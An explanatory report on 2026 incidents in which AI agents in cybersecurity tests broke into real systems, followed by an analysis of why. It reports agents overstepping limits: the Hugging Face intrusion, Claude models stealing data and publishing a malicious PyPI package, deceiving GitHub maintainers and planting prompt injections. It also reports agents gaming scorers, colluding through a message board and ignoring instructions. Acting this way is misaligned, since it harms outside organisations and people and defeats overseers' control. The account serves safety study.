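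Early reports gave a simpler motive. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, described a plot to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI also writes in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

To check the motive, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or trajectories for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent interested in either the scorer or solutions might have wanted old trajectories.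 However, many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal, so the scorer is the more plausible main target.

Some agents had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines had reasoned only that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the other agents. The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the computers that ran the test's targets. They found none, and the coordinator then seems to have stopped pursuing the attack.

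### The intrusion, 9 to 13 July

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it got out by exploiting the package server.

The server was awkward for heavy use, and the agents soon found a better route. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, without requiring a login. Agents broke into the application and gained a computer outside OpenAI where they could run commands with full internet access. Modal has confirmed that the intrusion did not compromise its own platform. The agents also used a leaked password for an account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and stored tools and stolen credentials there.

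On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid ones, while Wijk and colleagues, who wrote their report before seeing OpenAI's, count two. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to get into private datasets. Some agents requested access, and a few of the requests succeeded.

Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, including credentials for the company's production environment, the live systems behind its website. The credentials were on the board within half an hour. Hundreds of agents then stopped work on other projects to focus on Hugging Face. By the afternoon about 700 were taking part in the attack, which accounted for roughly 60 percent of the board's traffic.

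Shortly after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the site. Agents built a tool to control more workers remotely. By about midnight, they had taken full control of at least one of the underlying machines and gained administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines that the company manages together. OpenAI says it took the agents under 13 hours to get from the first commands on one worker to administrator access across several clusters.

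At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI model had classified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The intrusion continued with far fewer agents, and some of its most serious steps came afterwards. Late that evening, agents used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's private network, and in the early hours of 13 July they downloaded its source code. The number of agents involved on 11 July is therefore a poor guide to how many such an attack needs.

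Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, they had:

- run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging platform;
- copied private data, including a 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account.

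They also changed one private code repository and proposed a further change to it, but nothing they wrote reached Hugging Face's released software.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, mostly from logs on a sandbox the agents had used, so the full number is probably higher.

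Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, but it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI's summary also refers to "limited internal data", but its detailed chronology reports that the benchmark file came from a user's account and that agents placed some private data in public repositories. In one of those cases, the agent encrypted the data before uploading it.

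### The agents that held back

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Their chains of thought show that many knew the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised the same limit but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

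Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and it decided to stay away from what it called malicious activity. The researchers don't say whether any others did the same.

Another agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It reasoned that restarting or deleting them would be outside its task and would carry "huge ethical risks". As far as the researchers know, it left the machines alone, but it kept exploring Hugging Face with credentials it had no right to use.

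In another case, an agent found email credentials on the hijacked CyberGym application and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It posted the idea to the board and asked for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be unwanted contact or social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the plan.

The first agent identified the objector as 38148C, apparently the same agent that found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and built the first successful attack on the site. If so, it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers, so its veto is weak evidence of any general reluctance to do harm.

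No agent tried to tell a human what was happening. The researchers searched all of the trajectories and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone, but they did not look for a way. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated it as the authority. One agent found a private key in some logs and asked the board to contain the leak urgently.

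### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. In a notice published on 16 July, it described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents and said it had used its own AI for much of the detection and analysis. It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

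An attack on OpenAI's own systems alerted the company. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the package server's store and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also broke out of the package server onto the machine it ran on, moved into OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

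A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day about unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. Agents read the 956 secrets between the alert and the start of the shutdown. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent completed one of the challenges in the way the test intended.

At that point OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff searched the files that agents had stored at Organization 1, found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers and announced this on 21 July.

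Staff disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for the board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections in its products. They lacked the filters that OpenAI switches off for cybersecurity evaluations. They also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that customers' agents have in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The reviewer is another model that checks actions requiring extra permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

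After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate with the Codex software and instructions could be less than 1 percent of the rate with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for testing research models. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on a set of trajectories from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

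These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But a test of hacking ability can't run with a filter that blocks hacking, so OpenAI could not have left all its protections on. It might have been able to use the reviewer during the test if the reviewer had stopped only actions against systems other than the target. Without these protections, OpenAI depended on the sandboxes and the network controls around them, and the shared package server gave the agents a way past both.

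OpenAI also points out that the model behind most of the attack was a prototype it never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did some of the same things. One ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These agents differed from the ones customers use mainly in having fewer safeguards and, in some runs, far larger reasoning budgets.

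## Which other agents reached outside systems in 2026?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package server before they could attack Hugging Face. In most of the other cases that came to light in 2026, the agents already had internet access. Some testers had enabled it by mistake, and one had done so deliberately to make the test realistic. The main question is what the agents did once they reached real systems, and whether they realised the systems were real.

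Most of the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, so they had instructions to break into something. But an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June was only assigned to research medical spending.

### Anthropic reviews its old tests

OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff started the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day they had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of the runs had hit the same organisation. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and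 the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks for their developers, built the environments used in all six runs. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude did in fact have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until the review. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

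The break-ins needed little skill. Claude used ordinary weaknesses such as weak passwords and services that did not ask for a login.

### A fictional company with a real namesake

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It broke into that business's live application, downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. It continued until the application stopped responding.

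The model identified the website as real and wrote in its chain of thought that the 433 people listed there were real users. It eventually identified the system as real in all four runs against this company, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic later paused copies of the trajectory at various points and questioned the model. It said it had permission in 75 percent of its answers. When the researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. So Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but it rarely raised the matter itself. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack, the model questioned the site's ownership or its own authorisation in only 1.5 percent of the replays.

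### A malicious package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, did more to reach its target. During its exercise, it found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, and wait for the company to install it.

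To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number. The model searched for a free number, then tried to get money to pay for one, partly by looking for cryptocurrency. After hundreds of actions, it found an email service that did not require a number. Anthropic says a human contestant who had to go this far would probably have realised that the package was going to the real PyPI.

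The package was public for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, but 15 real computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials while checking the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model had not identified the company before it published the package.

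Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and that publishing the package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security scanners began installing its package, it assumed that they were part of the exercise too.

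### The model that stopped

An internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5 compromised the last of the three organisations. Its practice target, a machine set to run for only 24 hours, shut down while the model was still working. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It ran a long series of tests to check whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

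The agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It then used exposed credentials and SQL injection to break into a company's application, and downloaded files. It later recognised the name of a real company, concluded that the system was outside its task, and stopped the attack without anyone telling it to.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. This fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better, although the company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

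An experiment that Anthropic published in September makes the original outcome look less encouraging. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company's name and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of these replays, so the original outcome may have been luck. The replays are an imperfect guide, because another Claude model had to invent the results of each command, and a model with a small chance of stopping at every step may still stop after more than ten.

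### A correction and a fourth break-in

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. In an experiment that showed why, researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as the faulty setup.

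It also reported a fourth break-in, which the July search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model realised that the task had become impossible and used the command for giving up, but the command did not work because Anthropic had set it up wrongly. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It rarely considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

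Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others because the model tried to abandon the task. However, trying to give up did not make the model more careful about whose machine it entered.

Anthropic staff found the January run only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from both training and testing, and found no other case of similar severity. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but the search relied on automated filters and on Claude to review the transcripts they flagged.

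### One testing company, several developers

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website during a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that the prompt had again included the false statement that the model had no internet access, and that the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic vulnerability, then found credentials for the site and used them. OpenAI has not named the model.

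Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* lists Google among the developers whose recent tests have raised doubts about safeguards, but does not describe what a Google model did.

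Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* names no customers, but says that every disclosure after 30 July stems from the same issue. The company had built a scenario in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to get into a production database. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name is not in use, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The disclosures by several developers are therefore closer to one badly prepared test that several models took than to several independent discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the Anthropic cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

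Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one, and only Opus 4.7 was misled by a company's name. Anthropic calls the internet connection a misconfiguration, and Irregular says it was unintentional. However, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the matter as saying that the sandboxes had internet access to make the results realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If that is right, the mistake was more a failure to settle who was responsible for containing the models than a technical error.

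Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about the models' skill but less convincing about their behaviour, because Irregular's own instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, and the models stayed there in the vast majority of runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

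### A British test with the internet switched on

AISI, the British institute, deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools. It also had the developers' cybersecurity filters turned off, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models. From 25 to 28 July it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. The agents had to break through three connected environments to find a flag. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but according to OpenAI it did not explain how they could use the internet.

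AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. AISI cautions that the 19 actions are not 19 separate incidents, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and invented several people to persuade one volunteer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, it altered traces of its earlier activity and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run the files, and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to pick up.

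The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. It had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way without being specifically prompted to.

Agents in the British test also found one another, as OpenAI's agents had on the package server. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another developer's agent had exposed and used it while looking for a way into the simulated network. In its other unsanctioned action, it put a server holding attack code on the public internet. OpenAI says that this did not work and that there is no evidence that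 any outside system contacted the server.

It is difficult to say how often the agents knowingly overstepped. AISI is unsure when they understood that they were dealing with real people, and a mistake in its prompt for some runs led agents to think they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

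On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier than most of these but became public later. OpenAI was using an agent internally, without the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes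 statistics.

The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a vulnerability that let it run instructions on the server without an account. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. In its email to the agency, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held only aggregated statistics, according to BOL News. The agent also visited three other Australian government websites, where officials say it saw only public information.

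This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, so accounts that use American time date it to 18 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

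Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 23 September while in New York. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long. The government set up a taskforce, and Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

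OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. It described the work as an evaluation, but BOL News called it a training exercise. Training, unlike an evaluation, could have made the models more likely to break in again.

### How the cases compare

The table gives the cases in the order in which they came to light.

| Agent | Setting | Instruction | Missing boundary | Action | Who noticed |
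|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Capture-the-flag exercise | Find a user's name; told it had no internet | Internet connected by mistake; real company with a similar name | Took user data and deleted an account | Its developer, reviewing old runs in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Capture-the-flag exercise | Find the flag; told it had no internet | Internet connected by mistake | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | Its developer, in the same review |
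| Internal Claude research model | Capture-the-flag exercise | Find the flag; told it had no internet | Internet connected by mistake; target shut down early | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | Its developer, in the same review |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | Capture-the-flag exercise | Find hidden information; told it had no internet | Internet connected by mistake; real site with the target's name | Broke into the site and used its credentials | The testing company, which told the developer on 29 July |
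| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Government test on simulated networks | Attack the listed networks only | Internet switched on, with no rules for its use | Tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code; misused outside accounts | The institute's security team, on 28 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Capture-the-flag exercise | Find the flag; told it had no internet | Internet connected by mistake; no working way to give up | Took control of an outsider's machine and read personal information | Its developer, in August, seven months later |
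| Internal OpenAI agent | Research task | Research medical spending | Usual safeguards absent; flaw in the portal | Read non-public files | Its developer, by 12 August |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents involved different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The dates support him. AISI had general security monitoring running and caught its agents within three days of starting the test, while developers who relied on reading old transcripts took weeks to months to discover the activity. AISI concedes that monitoring designed for the test could have caught its agents sooner.

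Developers did not always disclose incidents promptly after noticing them. Anthropic informed the organisations it could reach within three days of identifying its first three cases, while OpenAI took about four weeks to email Services Australia after documenting the breach. After Reuters reported on another case of unintended behaviour by OpenAI's models, the company said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such cases, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

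Experts disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the systems in the tests did what people asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

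Mitchell's argument fits Opus 4.7 and the unnamed OpenAI model fairly well, since both had orders to attack a company and found one with the right name. It fits Mythos 5 less well in the British test, where the prompt listed the permitted targets. The Medicare case, which became public after both experts had spoken, fits least well, because the agent had a research question to answer and nobody had asked it to hack.

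## Why do agents look for ways round their limits?

No developer has traced this behaviour to a single cause. Anthropic searched the training data of several Claude models after its incidents and found no definite cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the models' part in that attack to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

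Some of the causes lie in a model's training and others in the situation an agent meets, and they usually act together. For example, an agent that has learned to keep going no matter what may do no harm for months, until somebody gives it a task it can't finish.

### How training rewards a cheat on an impossible task

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the sales report again, but this time the figures are nowhere the agent is allowed to look. The model makes a group of attempts at the task, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of its group. One widely used formula gives each attempt an *advantage*, a number that sets how strongly training will encourage or discourage the actions in it:

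A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards vary) both come from the group. If 63 of 64 attempts honestly report that the file is missing and score 0, and one copies the old draft and scores 1, the mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The attempt that cheated gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each honest attempt gets about −0.13. These numbers are illustrative. No laboratory has disclosed training the models in the 2026 incidents this way.

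If all 64 attempts had been honest, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. If one attempt had cheated and another had found a legitimate solution, both would have received about +5.6, because the formula uses only the reward. An impossible task has no legitimate solutions, so training can encourage only cheating. Once half the attempts copy the draft, each copy gets +1 and each honest report gets −1, so training discourages each honest report about eight times as strongly as it did at the start.

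Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came close to testing this directly. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct solution would fail. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta, with a method based on this formula, and put hints about possible hacks in its instructions. The model never started hacking in some runs, but in the others it was hacking nearly every task by the end of training, which lasted only 24 rounds.

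OpenAI found a similar trend when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Complex cheating had become more common as training went on. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or scoring code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

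According to Anthropic's records, some of the tasks that trained Claude Mythos 5 to use websites and applications had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the site was only a simulation. The impossible tasks prompted this behaviour, but training did not strengthen it overall. It fell from about 0.65 percent of attempts at such tasks to 0.14 percent over the course of training. Training does not reinforce a trick that earns no reward, however often an agent tries it.

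### Tasks with no permitted solution

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had solved all but 198 of them. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

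This is strong evidence of where the activity came from, but weaker evidence of why it happened. Some of the 198 tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. An agent that can't finish also runs longer, which gives it more time to come across a message board. OpenAI says that agents using unusually large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident.

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to isolating the cause. It used the internal research model whose practice target had shut down while the model was still working. Researchers replayed the record from that point with an added instruction that if the environment was broken, the model could end the task with a command, as long as it gave a valid reason, and would not be penalised. In every replay the model gave up within four turns. When they started instead from the later point at which the model was reasoning about whether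 its internet connection was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of replays. Apparently the model would stop if it was offered a way to do so early enough.

An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way round its limits, but whether it does so also depends heavily on the model. Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated work in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. No agent could complete the work without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, never tried.

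### Persistence, and instructions that fade

Developers want agents to persist, because an agent that gives up at the first error is of little use. But it is hard to teach a model when to stop without also making it lazy. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos 5. The company had begun to build training tasks that were blocked by a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model less willing to work.

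Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the new tasks and one without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

A later experiment supports this judgement. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and trained a copy of it on more tasks of this kind. They scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they reasoned their way past rules. The median score was 6 for the halfway version, 2 for the copy and 4 for the model Anthropic released. The scores come from an AI grader and 12 scenarios, but the difference is large.

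Instructions can also lose their effect during long runs. Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the effect can weaken well before that. Researchers replayed runs from points where Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful, adding a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had worked for one turn since the reminder, and in 40 percent when it had worked for three. It never stopped without a reminder.

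The model could still read the reminder after three turns, but its own recent activity seems to have influenced it more, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". The model's answers about harm changed in much the same way. Shortly after it decided to publish a malicious package, it admitted in about 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. Within 200 actions the figure had dropped to about 15 percent, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

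The admissions partly returned after the system replaced the run's long history with a summary for the second time. This fits the idea that the accumulated history had kept the model behaving the same way, but it happened in a single run.

### Instructions that compete with the score

An agent may also have to choose between conflicting demands. There is little direct evidence on contradictory instructions, but researchers have tested instructions that forbid what the scoring rewards. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open models on programming tasks with a scorer that a submission could fool. The models' instructions described the tricks, and different versions ranged from asking the models to use them to banning them. The ban delayed the hacking and made it less common, but all four models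 still learned to hack.

Larger commercial models also break such rules knowingly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, says that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even as they refer to it in their reasoning. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then wrote, "Yet goal solution."

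When agents look for ways round their limits, they often reason about how their work will be scored. Anthropic examined the training runs in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and argued its way past it, which made up about 2 to 3 percent of all runs. In 42 percent of these cases, the model argued that the tests would not check whether it had kept to the constraint. It once decided that closing a program by force broke its instructions, but that the score depended only on the final state of a file. In another 16 percent, it guessed what the answer key was likely to contain and gave that answer, even when it had worked out a different one.

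OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning *metagaming*. An immediate reward can't explain it in the Hugging Face case, because the agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. More plausibly, they had learned to work out what a scorer rewards, and kept doing so even when they guessed wrong.

### Goals and habits from other agents

An agent that hesitates can go ahead after another agent tells it to. OpenAI describes one that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, though the second had no authority to give it. Other agents that read the board declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

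The board let agents persuade one another openly, but a habit can also spread without persuasion. In the main part of their study, Hu and colleagues asked whether an agent that has learned to hack can pass the habit on through its work. They used an ordinary scorer and a strict one. The ordinary scorer ran its tests in a program that also loaded files the model had written, so a submission could interfere with the tests instead of passing them. The strict scorer called the submitted program directly, and the researchers used it only for checking. They counted a submission as a hack if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary scorer and failed the strict one.

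The hacking habit came from two small models that had read synthetic documents about the testing software and then learned to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers showed other models, which lacked this training, three to ten passing submissions from one of these two and asked them to solve a different problem. If a model's first attempt failed, it saw the error message and could try again.

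The table shows results for several commercial models given ten examples from the source whose behaviour spread more readily. The two columns are percentages of different totals, because the models retried only the tasks they had failed at first.

| Model | First attempts that were hacks | Initially failed tasks with a hack on a later try |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
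| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Much smaller models had therefore led some of the strongest commercial models to hack. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick at first, but it did so in about a quarter of the tasks where its own solution had failed, which again suggests that being stuck plays a role. Most of the open models rarely hacked on their first attempts. The researchers think some of these lacked the ability to carry out the trick, so a low hacking rate is not always a sign of good behaviour.

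The habit also outlived its source. The researchers set up chains in which each agent learned from the passing submissions of the agent before it, and only the first agent learned from the original hacker. Whether hacks spread or die out in such a chain depends, when they are still rare, on a number like the one that epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it adopts the hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and u₀ is the share of tasks it can solve honestly. Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 10 percent chance of adopting the hack when one of them is a hack. If it can solve 40 percent of the tasks honestly, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads. If it can solve 80 percent, R is about 0.63 and honest solutions displace the hack.

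The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks the hacks often persisted. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one trick became more common along the chain after its original source was gone, and the code gained increasingly persuasive comments justifying it.

Hacking also carried over from programming to planning. The source models had trained only as programmers, but they put hacks into the plans that researchers asked them to write in ordinary language. Every model given one source model's plans carried out some of these hacks, while plans from a normal model led to almost none. Another agent that had to assign the work often preferred the hacking programmer, whose record of passed tests looked good.

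Not all of this copying was a decision to cheat. The trick that spread more easily came in a file that looks like part of an ordinary test setup, and a model may have reused it for that reason. The study is good evidence that cheating methods can spread through shared work. It is weaker evidence about how the Hugging Face agents adopted one another's goals, because the study's agents solved programming exercises and had nothing to gain by attacking anyone.

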